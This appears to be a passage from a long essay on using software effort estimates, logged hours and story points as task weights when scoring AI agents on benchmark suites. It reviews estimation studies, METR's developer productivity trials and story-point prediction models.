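By this formula, tasks estimated at under about two hours tend to take longer than estimated, and tasks with higher estimates tend to take less time than estimated. Tasks estimated at one hour took 1.36 hours on average, and those estimated at 100 hours took 63. *What is known about software effort estimation in 2021* (Jones, 2021) gives an exponent of about 0.9 for several datasets.

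This result depends on sorting the tasks by their estimates, and sorting by actual hours reverses it. When straight lines are fitted to the logarithms, the exponent for predicting actual from estimated hours and the exponent for predicting estimated from actual hours multiply to the square of r_log. For SiP, that square is just over 0.70 and the first exponent is 0.87, so the second is about 0.70/0.87, or 0.8. Estimates therefore rise less than proportionally with actual hours, which compresses the differences between tasks.

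Jones refitted the curve with an allowance for random error in the estimates, to find out how the developers' judgement itself changed with task size. The allowance came from a small experiment in which seven people estimated the same six tasks twice. Shape of Code reports an exponent between 1.03 and 1.07 for the refitted curve, so actual hours rise almost in proportion to estimated hours. That corresponds to compression with a power of about 0.95, far milder than the 0.7 in the previous section's example. This result rests on one company and on the errors of seven people, but it is the best evidence available that developers' bias hardly changes with size for tasks of up to a few days.

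The uncorrected exponent of 0.87 is still relevant to a tester who has only one noisy label per task, because it predicts how long a task with a given label will take. In the ten-task suite, agent A solves everything except the 16-hour and 40-hour tasks and scores 29%. If those hours were labels that followed SiP's pattern, the long tasks would take less time relative to the short ones than their labels imply, and A's true score would be 35%. With perfectly consistent estimators and an exponent of 1.05, it would be 27%. Both differences are smaller than the scatter of about 20 points that random errors with a sigma of 1.05 would cause in A's score.

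SiP's large estimates may also be unusual. Big requests first went into the system with a rough estimate, and the team normally replaced them with smaller tasks before starting work. Sometimes a client approved the rough estimate unchanged. An estimate like that differs from a label an annotator has carefully chosen for a 40-hour task.

In a Leiden University thesis, *Monitoring Effort Overruns in Software Maintenance*, Pluutus (2026) studied 1,623 completed changes from a five-year maintenance project at the consultancy Netcompany. These tasks were larger, averaging about 33 hours each. Of the first estimates, 53.4% were too low, 31.4% were too high and 15.3% were exactly right. Only 38.5% were within two hours of the actual time. The estimates were too low more often than SiP's, as compression would predict for longer tasks, but the two companies also differ in clients, contracts and habits.

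Pluutus did not test whether the bias changed with size. Its closest result concerns the 44.9% of changes whose estimate the team revised at least once. Changes with more revisions took more hours, but their initial estimates were not larger and were often small. Many long tasks thus began as short ones that grew. When tasks are sorted by actual hours, this looks like compression, but it would also happen if tasks grew at random.

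Of the recorded changes to an estimate, 46.8% came after the team had already worked all the hours in the previous estimate. The last estimate on a closed ticket therefore often reflects hours already worked, and comparing it with the logged total would make the estimates look much more accurate than they were. Testers who take weights from a company's tracker need the first estimate from the ticket's history to measure accuracy.

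### How far to trust logged hours

The comparisons so far treat logged hours as the truth, but a log can be wrong, and the estimate can influence the work it is meant to predict.

Logged hours can exceed an estimate because the task grew. If a client adds a requirement halfway through, the estimate may still have been right for the original request. The logged hours are often the better weight, since an agent typically has to pass tests written for the finished change. They would still be too high if they included time spent negotiating with the client, which the agent never has to do.

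The estimate can also affect how long people take. Jørgensen warns that too high an estimate can lower productivity, in line with Parkinson's law that work expands to fill the time available. Too low an estimate can lead to poorer work that someone has to redo later. Both effects bring the logged hours closer to the estimate, which then looks more accurate than it would if nobody had seen it.

The exact matches in SiP's data are suspicious because unpredictable work should not end on the hour so often. Of 1,525 tasks estimated at one hour, 44% have a logged time of exactly one hour. Developers may have filled the remaining minutes, hurried to finish by the hour, or tidied up afterwards and counted that too, and Jones could not tell from the data which of these happened. Rounding also contributes, since SiP's developers had to account for seven hours every day and had largely given up using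 a timer. Shape of Code found no spikes at round durations in timestamps that a code editor had recorded automatically for 144 professional developers.

SiP's sigma of 0.7 is probably too low for outside annotators, who lack the advantages SiP's estimators had. Those estimators knew the code, usually did the work themselves and could adjust the work or the log to match the estimate.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

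A randomised trial by METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), collected forecasts and times under closer supervision. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on 246 issues, which took about two hours each, in repositories they had contributed to for five years on average. Before starting an issue, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI tools. Issues were then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

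The developers' forecasts had a correlation with recorded time of 0.59 on issues without AI and 0.64 on issues with it. A correlation of 0.59 means that the forecasts account for about 35% of the variation in time, which is modest for people who knew the code so well. This is partly because developers had to split any issue that would take more than about two hours, which narrowed the range of task lengths.

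Developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The issues actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

The forecasts for work without AI matter most for hour weights, and they were good on average. Developers forecast a mean of 106 minutes for the issues they then did without AI, and the published averages imply that those issues took about 100. They forecast 87 minutes for the issues they did with AI, which took about 135. So they misjudged the effect of the tools much more than they misjudged the tasks. An annotator who has come to rely on AI could make the same mistake when estimating how long a task would take without it.

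Becker and colleagues also checked the developers' self-reported times against screen recordings. On the recorded issues, the slowdown was 25% by the length of the recordings and 24% by the developers' reports. Developers deliberately dropped 24 issues, 11 of them because they proved too hard. Those 11 would probably have been among the largest overruns, but datasets of completed tasks omit them.

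The slowdown was measured with AI tools that are now long out of date. For a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, and recorded more than 800 tasks. With AI allowed, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

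METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the real effect is larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and some people declined to take part. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task took, because they worked on other things while the agents ran. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) used deliberately generous assumptions to adjust for the missing tasks and people, and estimated a speedup of about 20%.

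Self-reported speedups are much higher than measured ones. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured speedups, reported the smallest gain in the value of their work of any group. Multiplying hours worked with AI by a self-reported speedup is therefore not a reliable way to estimate unaided hours.

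Measured times for unaided work are also becoming harder to find. Tasks at Kultrix averaged 5.6 hours and took about half an hour less when the person had access to a language model. Nobody assigned access at random or recorded who used it, and Shape of Code predicts that future records will contain few tasks done without it. Testers who want to know how long an engineer takes without AI will increasingly have to rely on old records or pay people to work without it, and many of METR's developers were unwilling to do that for $50 an hour.

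## Repeated estimates of the same software task

Timing a task shows how wrong an estimate was. Asking the same person again on another day, or asking someone else, takes less work and shows how much the estimate varies. People who do the same task also take different amounts of time.

### One person, two estimates

In Grimstad and Jørgensen's *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, seven experienced consultants estimated 60 change requests for a web-based database system in three half-day sessions about a month apart. They had the system's documentation but not its source code, and gave the most likely number of hours they would need for each request. Six of the requests came up twice, in different sessions. Grimstad and Jørgensen assumed that the consultants would not recognise the repeats among so many tasks.

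The higher of a consultant's two estimates of the same task exceeded the lower by an average of 71% and a median of 50%. The gap was above 25% in 28 of the 42 pairs, and every consultant had at least one pair in which the higher estimate was at least double the lower. Estimates were no more consistent for long tasks, with an average gap of 93% when both estimates exceeded eight hours and 68% for the other pairs.

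Consistent estimates were not necessarily accurate. About a year earlier, the seven consultants had estimated other tasks on the same system and then carried them out. The one with the lowest median gap between repeated estimates, 11%, had a median error of 81% on those earlier tasks.

Grimstad and Jørgensen published all 84 estimates, so we can see how using them as weights would affect an agent's score. Suppose the six tasks are a suite, and an agent solves all of them except the fifth, which the consultants as a group thought was the longest. Each consultant's estimates then give two weighted scores for the same agent.

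| Consultant | Score with first estimates | Score with second estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 67% |
| 2 | 71% | 68% |
| 3 | 74% | 52% |
| 4 | 77% | 80% |
| 5 | 29% | 58% |
| 6 | 38% | 50% |
| 7 | 86% | 78% |

Consultant 5 first estimated the unsolved task at 80 hours and later at 30, which doubles the agent's score. Consultants 2 and 4 gave much steadier estimates, which changed the agent's score by less than four points.

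### Several people, one task

The scores differ even more between consultants, from 29% to 86% with the first estimates, partly because some people estimate high on everything. Consultant 1's figures were typically 3.7 times consultant 3's. Shape of Code's *Employment in the software business* reports the same tendency in many datasets and links it to the individual's attitude to risk. This kind of difference cancels in the weighted score if one person labels the whole suite.

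Disagreement about which tasks are long does not cancel out. Consultant 6 estimated 40 hours for the fifth task both times, while consultant 7 estimated seven hours and then eight.

Estimates of whole projects show a similar spread. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite a 1990 study in which 14 project leaders estimated the same project at 28 person-months on average, with a standard deviation of 18. Giving the leaders formal estimation models reduced the standard deviation only to 14.

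In a larger test, Simula Research Laboratory in Norway asked companies to bid to build a small web system for keeping track of the lab's studies. All 35 bidders worked from the same 11-page specification. Their estimates ran from 78 to 654 hours, with a mean of 275, and the highest price was almost 30 times the lowest. In *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus compared the prices with bids for Norwegian road projects of about the same cost and found that the road bids varied only about a third as much.

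These studies report spread in different units, but assuming lognormal estimates puts them on one scale. Sigma around the typical estimate is then about 0.59 for the 14 project leaders, 0.61 for the 35 prices, 0.57 for a second bidding study of 30 companies from Eastern Europe and Asia, and 0.66 for the seven consultants. A sigma of about 0.6 therefore seems a reasonable guess for how much professionals disagree on one specification, although a price also reflects how much a company wants the contract.

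Experience explains some of the disagreement. Jørgensen notes in *The "Magic Step" of Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation* that the companies with the least relevant experience typically made the lowest bids. If the same is true of annotators, a suite covering several fields will have labels that are too low in the fields its annotators know least.

Looking at the task more than once may also make estimates more consistent. In *An empirical study of software project bidding* (Jørgensen and Carelius, 2004), 17 of the 35 companies had given a rough price based on an incomplete description before their final bids. Anda and colleagues found that these companies' final bids varied less than the others'.

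### Anchors and irrelevant information

An anchor is a number, such as a client's budget or a deadline, that an estimator has seen beforehand and that pulls the estimate towards it. In a summary for InfoQ, Jørgensen adds that wording can mislead in the same way, for example when a client asks what a "small and simple" project will cost.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that vary the information given with a fixed task. *The Impact of Irrelevant Information on Estimates of Software Development Effort*, by Grimstad and Jørgensen, reports three of them. Groups of professionals received specifications with the same requirements, but some groups' specifications also included information that had no bearing on the effort. Grimstad and Jørgensen later described the effect of such information as strong, even when estimators knew and accepted that it was irrelevant.

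*The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* (Aranda, 2011) reviews a field experiment in which Jørgensen and Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects. Some companies received extra information, such as a client's unrealistic cost expectations. Wholly irrelevant details influenced the estimates much less than in the laboratory, but details that mattered for the development work and gave a false idea of the effort could still shift the estimates a lot.

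Annotators work under conditions somewhere between the two. They are paid to estimate and have no contract to win, but they usually spend minutes on a task where a bidding company spends days. An issue in a public repository may also contain anchors, such as a maintainer's remark that the fix is trivial or an old estimate in the comments. These anchors differ from task to task, so the errors they cause do not cancel. Jørgensen and Grimstad, in *Avoiding Irrelevant and Misleading Information When Estimating Development Effort*, conclude that the only really effective protection is not to see such information at all. A tester could remove this information from the issue before an annotator reads it.

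### How people arrive at a number

A reviewer could correct a bad estimate if the estimator explained how they got it. Jørgensen found very few such explanations when he filmed seven teams (17 people) at a large consultancy while each team estimated two projects. The transcripts, about 180 pages, contained more than 500 estimates. In about 80% of the passages that led to a figure, nobody gave a reason for it. In half of these, someone simply asserted a number, such as a developer whose gut feeling was that a job would take 800 hours. In the other half, the team negotiated until everyone could accept the number, arguing about what felt too low or too high.

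About 5% of the passages compared the work with an earlier project, and another 5% used a rule of thumb. One developer allowed 6 hours for a simple user screen, 15 for a medium one and 60 for a difficult one. The estimate depends on which category a screen falls into, but nobody discussed what made a screen medium or difficult.

People might explain more in writing, so Jørgensen also analysed 52 descriptions that estimators wrote about their own projects. Around 60% did not explain how the estimator converted the work into hours. The estimators could describe how they had split the project into parts, but not why a part should take 40 hours rather than 60. Jørgensen calls this conversion the "magic step" and believes that people are unable, rather than unwilling, to describe it. If he is right, asking annotators to justify their labels will show how they understood the task, and so can expose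 a misreading, but it won't show whether their hours are right.

### Group discussion and planning poker

Teams often estimate together in the hope that members will correct each other, but Moløkken-Østvold, in *Combining Software Estimates*, notes a common finding in psychology that group discussion increases the biases members already have. If most of a team is optimistic, the discussion could make it more optimistic.

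Moløkken and Jørgensen (2003), in *Software Effort Estimation*, had experts with different backgrounds combine their estimates in unstructured discussion and found that this made them less optimistic. One likely reason is that people usually underestimate because they forget parts of the work, and a group remembers more of them. A tester or a database specialist will think of steps that a programmer leaves out.

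Planning poker adds a rule to keep the first person who speaks from anchoring everyone else's estimates. Each member privately chooses a card with an estimate on it, and everyone shows their cards at once. The team then discusses the differences and repeats the round until the estimates are close. In one of Jørgensen's transcripts, a project leader tried to avoid anchoring by asking the developer to go first, because otherwise the developer would only think the same as the leader.

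*Combining Estimates With Planning Poker* (Moløkken-Østvold and Haugen) studied a real project in which the team used planning poker for half of the tasks. The team's agreed estimates were less optimistic than a mechanical combination of the members' individual estimates for the same tasks, and closer to the actual effort. So the discussion improved the estimates beyond the gain from pooling several opinions. The study covered a single project, and its developers knew the code.

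Planning poker ends in a single figure, so the final label doesn't show how much the team disagreed. A team that agreed on 12 hours from the start and a team whose first estimates ranged from 4 to 40 can both end up at 12. Testers can keep the first round of cards to see which labels are doubtful. If discussion makes estimates less optimistic, it improves hour weights only when the correction is proportionally larger for some tasks than for others. Long tasks probably have more forgotten steps than short ones, in which case discussion would reduce compression, the tendency to underestimate long tasks more than short ones.

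### Several people doing the same task

Simula chose four of the 35 bidders and paid each of the four to build the system, in parallel and without contact with the others. Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus kept the conditions as similar as they could, but deliberately picked companies with very different prices. Each team had two developers and a project manager, and all used Java. Every developer had at least three years of relevant education and three of industrial experience. The hours come from the teams' daily time sheets, which a research assistant checked for *A Multiple-Case Study of Software Effort Estimation based on Use Case Points*, by Anda, Benestad and Hove.

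| | Company A | Company B | Company C | Company D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated hours | 220 | 341 | 100 | 650 |
| Actual hours | 587 | 943 | 431 | 829 |
| Overrun | 167% | 177% | 331% | 28% |
| Hours on the largest feature | 157 | 148 | 99 | 147 |
| Share of all hours logged to features | 36% | 23% | 45% | 30% |

The slowest company took 2.2 times as long as the fastest to build almost identical functionality. The estimates differed by a factor of 6.5, but the companies ranked in nearly the same order by estimate as by actual hours. Companies B and D planned a lot of analysis and design, while C mostly wrote code and fixed it. Some of the disagreement between their estimates therefore correctly reflected differences in how they would work.

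The extra hours did not always produce better software. Simula accepted all four systems after testing them. D's system was easy to maintain, but C's was unreliable in later use and hard to maintain, and B's was also hard to maintain because its design was too complex for the job. C also left more of the work to Simula, which spent 155 hours on C's project and 85 to 108 on each of the others. Including Simula's hours reduces the ratio of B's time to C's from 2.2 to about 1.8. All four systems would pass a suite that checks only whether a system works, so 431 and 943 hours are both valid times for the task.

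The companies also divided their time differently among the system's nine features. If those features were a task suite, an agent that built only the largest one would score 23% with B's hours as weights and 45% with C's. C's figure is doubtful because C logged almost half of its time without assigning it to a feature. Without C, the scores still range from 23% to 36%.

Development time varies more between individual programmers than between companies, whose totals average over several people and many tasks. Anda and colleagues calculated the spread of development time for 80 implementations of one small program, using data collected to compare programming languages. With all languages pooled, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. It was about 90% of the mean for Java and just under half the mean for C.

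*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement for HST-Bench, a set of 753 search and coding tasks paired with human solution times. For most tasks, at least three computer science graduates or people with similar backgrounds were timed working independently. Two measures of agreement between their times gave 0.83 and 0.86, where 1 would mean identical times.

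The procedure removes several sources of disagreement. The tasks take an hour at most and have answers that are clearly right or wrong, so nobody can choose to do more thorough work. Annotators read each task before starting the clock and solved it as fast as they could, and their times counted only if the answer was correct. For the 79 hardest coding problems, Alazraki and colleagues used published estimates and checked eight of them with a stopwatch. The agreement is therefore little evidence about tasks that take a day or more.

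### How much of an estimate is about the task

By a rough calculation on a log scale, differences between the tasks account for about 62% of the variation in the seven consultants' estimates. Another 13% comes from some consultants estimating higher or lower than the others on everything, 10% from disagreements over particular tasks, and 15% from consultants giving a different estimate when they estimated the same task again. The 13% may be too high, because Grimstad and Jørgensen deliberately chose three accurate and three inaccurate estimators.

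Two estimates of a task therefore agree with a coefficient of about 0.85 when they come from the same consultant and about 0.62 when they come from different consultants. HST-Bench's coefficient for the measured times of different people is higher, at 0.83 to 0.86, but most of the gap could come from the range of tasks. The consultants' tasks had typical estimates of 2 to 16 hours, while HST-Bench's tasks take from a few seconds to an hour. On a log scale, estimators who disagreed as much as the consultants would reach about 0.9 on tasks with HST-Bench's range, so the coefficients do not show that measured times are more consistent than estimates. The better argument for timing people is that it records how long the work took.

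By this division, sigma is about 0.54 when one person labels the whole suite and 0.66 when each task has a different annotator. For 100 equally long tasks, the effective number of tasks is 74 with one annotator and 64 with many. Averaging several people's estimates would reduce the disagreement further.

Comparing estimates cannot reveal errors that all estimators share. The 35 bidders' estimates for the Simula system averaged 275 hours, but the four companies that built it needed 698 on average, more than the highest of the 35 estimates. Competition for the contract probably lowered the bids, but at least company A's estimate was a real mistake, since its manager was tempted to abandon the project halfway through because of the losses. If the sigma of 1.05 that METR measured against actual times is typical, disagreement between estimators as large as the consultants' would explain only about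 40% of the variance. The rest would come from misjudgements that estimators share on particular tasks and from real differences in how long people take.

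## Story points in open-source issue trackers

Few open-source projects log the hours a ticket takes, but many give their tickets story points, so a tester who builds a suite from public issue trackers will often have points but no hours. One team's points can serve as weights if they are roughly proportional to the time tickets take, so that an eight-point ticket takes about four times as long as a two-point ticket. If the tickets come from several teams, the tester also needs to know how to convert one team's points into another's.

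### How a team assigns points

A team assigns story points to each work item by comparing it with items it has already rated. *A deep learning model for estimating story points* (Choetkiertikul, Dam and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of "Standardize XD logging to align with Spring Boot", an issue in Spring XD, a system for processing large amounts of data. The team gave it eight points, so it should take eight times as much effort as a one-point issue. Teams often choose the number by playing planning poker, using cards that follow the Fibonacci sequence or something close to it (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on). The gaps between the numbers widen with size, so the team doesn't have to argue over whether a large item is a 12 or a 13.

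The gaps between cards reduce precision only slightly. Neighbouring cards above 1 differ by a factor of about 1.6, so rounding an exact value to the nearest card changes it by at most 30%. If the exact values are spread evenly between the cards, the rounding errors have a sigma of about 0.14. By the formula for equally long tasks, 100 tasks with only this error are equivalent to 98 without it.

Teams use points mainly to plan their iterations, or sprints, which usually last two to four weeks. The points a team finishes in a sprint are its velocity. If a team has a velocity of 20 in two-week sprints and the next release contains 100 points, it can expect to need ten weeks. The forecast works whatever a point means, as long as the meaning stays the same. If a team rates everything too low by the same factor, its velocity and the release total shrink together and the forecast doesn't change,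 just as a constant factor cancels in a weighted score.

### How scales differ between projects

Function points, an older measure of software size, follow standard rules, such as counting a program's inputs and outputs, so any trained person can apply them. Story points depend on one team's experience and habits, and Choetkiertikul and colleagues warn that they may not be useful outside that team, for example for comparing two teams' performance. Some teams treat one point as one hour, according to Shape of Code's *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (2026). Others use values that are not on the planning poker cards. In the data management project of LSST, an astronomy organisation, Shape of Code found that 28% of the values were not whole numbers.

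Choetkiertikul and colleagues collected 23,313 issues with points from 16 open-source projects. Six of the projects show how far the scales can differ.

| Project | Issues | Mean points | Median | Most common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuraCloud | 666 | 2.13 | 1 | 1 |
| Talend ESB | 868 | 2.16 | 2 | 1 |
| Spring XD | 3,526 | 3.70 | 3 | 1 |
| Mule | 889 | 5.08 | 5 | 5 |
| Aptana Studio | 829 | 8.02 | 8 | 8 |
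| Moodle | 1,166 | 15.54 | 8 | 5 |

Moodle's tickets average seven times as many story points as DuraCloud's. The tickets may have been larger, or each point may have stood for less work, and we can't determine which from the points alone. In a suite weighted by story points, with equal numbers of average tickets from both projects, Moodle's tickets would carry 88% of the weight.

Jørgensen and Escott, in *Relative estimates of software development effort*, found that when developers compared the sizes of two jobs, the ratios depended largely on the developer. Comparing items therefore did not remove differences between people, although a slow and a fast developer could in principle agree that one job is twice as big as another. Jørgensen and Escott also did not find relative estimates to be more accurate than absolute ones.

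### Points and development time

*On the Relationship Between Story Points and Development Effort in Agile Open-Source Software* (Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro, 2022) is the largest comparison of story points with development time. It covers 37,440 user stories (work items that describe something a user needs) from 37 open-source projects in TAWOS, a public collection of more than half a million issues described in *A Versatile Dataset of Agile Open Source Software Projects* (2022). Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro approximated the development time where the actual time was not available.

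For each project they calculated Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations between points and time. Averaged over the three measures, the correlation was strong in 7% of the projects (about 3), medium in 58% (about 21) and low in 35% (about 13).

They also checked whether a story point represented the same amount of time throughout a project, as it must to serve as a weight. Development time was often out of proportion to the points, and by this test the estimators misjudged 78% of cases.

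Approximate times could explain some of this. A ticket can stay open over a weekend, or while its developer works on something else, which weakens the correlation even if the points are right. However, Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro got similar results with actual development times, so the approximation cannot be the whole explanation.

Jellyfish's *Do Story Points Work to Predict Effort?* reports the same weak relationship in commercial teams, using data from customers of its engineering management software. At one customer, the median time to close an issue was about four days for one point, six for two points and eight for three. One-point issues commonly took anything from less than a day to three weeks or more. Jellyfish also estimated the working time spent on each issue, to account for developers who have several issues open at once. The correlation between working time and points was statistically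 significant in fewer than half of the more than 400 teams tested, and even in those it was usually weak. A small share of teams had a much stronger correlation.

The median three-point issue took only twice as long as the median one-point issue. Time spent waiting for review could account for part of this, because it adds about the same delay to every issue. But if working time follows the same pattern, points give large issues too much weight relative to small ones, which is the reverse of compression.

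Points did better in a team of three at a company that sells physical products and writes its own software. This was the first dataset Jones had seen with both story points and recorded working hours. The team's stories had one to five points, and it consistently underestimated them. The shares of estimates within a factor of two and within a factor of four were close to those at companies that estimate in hours, such as Software in Partnership, where sigma was about 0.7. The data covers one small team and a narrow range of tasks, but it suggests that estimating in points rather than hours does not in itself make estimates worse.

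### Points that change after planning

Issue trackers keep a history of each ticket, so researchers can see when a team changes its story points. Pasuksmit, Thongtanunam and Karunasekera (2022), in *Story points changes in agile iterative development*, studied 19,349 work items from seven open-source projects. They counted a change only if it came more than an hour after the team had put the item into a sprint, since some teams record their final figures late. On average, the points changed for 10% of a project's items, ranging from 3% in Appcelerator Studio to 17% in LSST's data management project. The average may be lower across open source as a whole, because the study left out three projects whose contributors said they generally don't change points.

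On average, 57% of the changed items went up, by a median of 58% to 100% depending on the project. The rest went down by a median of 40% to 67%. One refactoring task in Spring XD went from one point to ten after it turned out to be more complicated than expected. An LSST item fell from ten points to six when the team removed a subtask.

Many story point changes reflected changes to the task itself. By the paper's counts, the team edited the title or description of 35% of items whose points changed after planning, compared with 13% of the others. Edits to items with changed points were also more likely to alter the scope of the work rather than clarify it.

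Pasuksmit and colleagues then tested how well points reflected development time, which they measured from when a ticket was marked in progress to when it was marked done. Their models accounted for the ticket's type, its priority and the year. Points that never changed had a statistically significant relationship with time in six of the seven projects. For tickets whose points changed, the relationship was significant for the original points in four projects and for the final points in five. Far fewer tickets had changed points, only 16 in Appcelerator Studio, so significance was harder to reach. But the models based on unchanged points also predicted development time more accurately in all seven projects.

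Keeping the tickets whose points changed, about a tenth of the data, and using their final points seems better than dropping them. Dropping them would remove some tasks that turned out harder than they looked, and an agent may also find those tasks hard. The final points also usually match the finished change that the suite's tests check, though they may include hindsight, as the last estimates in Netcompany's tracker did.

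### Functional size as an alternative

Some researchers suggest replacing points with a measure of size that doesn't depend on the team. COSMIC function points, an international standard, count the movements of data that software has to perform, such as reading a record or sending a result to the user. *Experience of using COSMIC sizing in Agile projects* (Abran, Demirors and Symons, 2017) covers four organisations that developed different types of software. In each, the COSMIC size of a sprint or iteration correlated with effort much better than its story points did. *Effort Estimation with Story Points and COSMIC Function Points* (Commeyne, Abran and Djouab) is a comparison of the two measures in one company, where models based on COSMIC size had much smaller variances.

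Both studies appear on the website of COSMIC, the organisation behind the measure, and Abran is an author of both. The direction of their results is plausible, since counting by fixed rules should be more consistent than a team's judgement, but an independent test would be more convincing. The results for sprints are also weak evidence about single tickets, because errors on individual tickets partly cancel in a sprint's total.

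COSMIC size would be an awkward weight for many agent tasks. It measures the functions a user receives, so a bug that takes two days to find and one line to fix has a size close to zero. Someone would also have to work out the data movements of every ticket, often from a description of a few sentences.

### Story-point inflation

Velocity is a planning figure, but a manager can turn it into a target by asking for higher velocity or by comparing teams. The easiest way for a team to meet the target is to give more story points for the same work. If items that used to get three points now get five, velocity rises by two thirds, but the team delivers no more software. This can happen without cheating, because a team that hesitates between two point values now has a reason to choose the higher one. Teams also rate new items against old ones, so each generous rating makes the next more likely.

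The case for inflation rests mostly on this reasoning and on practitioners' accounts of their own teams. Measuring it would require the hours for comparable work by the same team over several years, before and after velocity became a target. The studies by Tawosi and by Pasuksmit had other aims. Pasuksmit and colleagues accounted for the year in their models in case the hours per point had changed, but their example, in which two points stood for two hours in 2015 and four in 2022, is hypothetical. The increases they found after planning are not evidence of inflation, because many came with extra work. The closest parallel is the margin that Software in Partnership's developers added to their hour estimates.

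Inflation matters for a suite only if its tickets come from different periods. Suppose that half of the tickets date from before a 50% inflation, that all of them take equally long, and that an agent solves 60% of the older tickets and 40% of the newer ones, perhaps because its training data contains solutions to the older public tickets. The agent's true score is 50%, but weighting by the inflated points gives 48%. This error is small next to the others in this section. If the points had doubled instead, the score would be 47%.

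AI tools could instead increase the amount of work a point covers. Shape of Code suggests that developers who work faster with language models will probably put more functionality into each task, so that their estimates stay at the familiar round numbers. Teams that equate a point with an hour might do the same, and a point from 2026 would then cover more work than a point from 2020.

### Pooling tickets from two teams

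In a hypothetical suite, teams X and Y each contribute four tickets. A story point averages four hours of work in team X and one hour in team Y, though neither team is perfectly consistent.

| Ticket | Points | True hours | Points × the team's hours per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| X2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| X3 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| X4 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Y1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Y2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Y3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
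| Y4 | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 40 | 73 | 73 |

Agent C solves all of team X's tickets and Y1 from team Y. Agent D solves all of team Y's tickets and X1 and X2 from team X. Their scores depend heavily on the weights.

| Weights | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| True hours | 67% | 59% |
| Points, pooled as they are | 35% | 80% |
| Points × the team's hours per point | 64% | 56% |
| Points ÷ the team's average points | 55% | 64% |
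| All weights equal (pass rate) | 63% | 75% |

Pooling the raw points halves C's score and puts D far ahead, although C solved more hours of work. Multiplying each ticket's points by its team's hours per point puts C back ahead and brings each score to within three points of its true value. The remaining error comes from inconsistency within each team, which a single factor per team cannot remove.

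Dividing by the team's average points doesn't require data on hours worked, but it assumes that the average ticket takes equally long in both teams. Team X's tickets take about 50% longer, and this difference is enough to give D the lead.

So the tester needs hours, and a tester who has them for every ticket doesn't need points. Rescaling is useful when only some tickets have logged hours, or when the tester can pay engineers to do a sample. The sample has to be fairly large. C stays ahead as long as the tester estimates that a point in team X is worth at least 3.25 points in team Y. The true value is four. If the hours per point vary from ticket to ticket with a sigma of 1.05, the tester gets the right order about two times in three with ten timed tickets per team, and about five times in six with 50.

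An easier way to estimate the hours per point is to divide the hours a team works in a sprint by its velocity. This overstates the hours per point when a team does a lot of work that has no points, because it counts the time spent on that work too. In Shape of Code's 2022 download of issues from LSST's data management project, only 41.5% of the completed issues had points. The error would differ in size from team to team, so it would not cancel out.

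Even a correct hours-per-point factor gives issues the wrong weights if time doesn't rise in proportion to points. At Jellyfish's customer, the factor would give three-point issues three times the weight of one-point issues, while the median times suggest twice the weight. With enough timed issues, the tester could instead use the average time for each point value on a team's scale.

### Predicting points from ticket text

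Researchers have tried for more than a decade to predict story points automatically from a ticket's title and description. The results also test how consistently teams assign points. If a team gives similar tickets similar points, a model trained on enough of its tickets should be able to predict the points for the next one.

Choetkiertikul and colleagues trained a neural network on each project's own tickets. The network reads a ticket's words in order and estimates its story points from them. They reported that it consistently beat simple baselines, such as giving every ticket the project's median points. In *Agile Effort Estimation*, Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro (2022) repeated the test of the later version of this model, Deep-SE, and added 31,960 tickets from 26 projects. Deep-SE beat the median by a statistically significant margin in only 8 of 42 cases, and adding tickets from other projects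 did not improve its estimates.

Giving every ticket the median is the same as weighting all of a project's tickets equally, as a plain pass rate does. By this measure, the model's predictions would seldom be clearly better weights than equal ones.

GPT2SP, a newer model, was reported to have errors 6–47% lower than Deep-SE's, but Tawosi and colleagues found a bug in the code that calculated its errors. After the correction, GPT2SP beat both Deep-SE and the median in only six of 16 projects. The difference was significant against the median in three projects and against Deep-SE in two.

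Rank correlations are somewhat more encouraging. *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning* (Khan, Xi and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on pairs of tickets, labelled only with which one needed more effort, and reached an average correlation of 0.34 with the teams' points. *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models* (Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) found that four general language models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 without seeing any examples from the project. These models were mostly small or are now outdated. The two best, from Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, rose to about 0.45 after seeing five examples that covered the project's point scale.

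The other two models, from Google and OpenAI, had rank correlations of about 0.35 but ordinary correlations of only about 0.25. Shetty and colleagues think these models got the order of the tickets roughly right but the project's scale wrong. Using a different unit would not by itself lower an ordinary correlation, so the models must also have misjudged the gaps between tickets, which matter as much as the order when story points are used as weights.

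Maha, Rahman and Roy (2026), in *Agile Story-Point Estimation*, had a language model estimate a ticket's story points after showing it the most similar past tickets from the same project, as a team might recall them in planning poker. On 23 projects, the method beat earlier models in several cases, but they found no statistically significant differences in performance across the projects.

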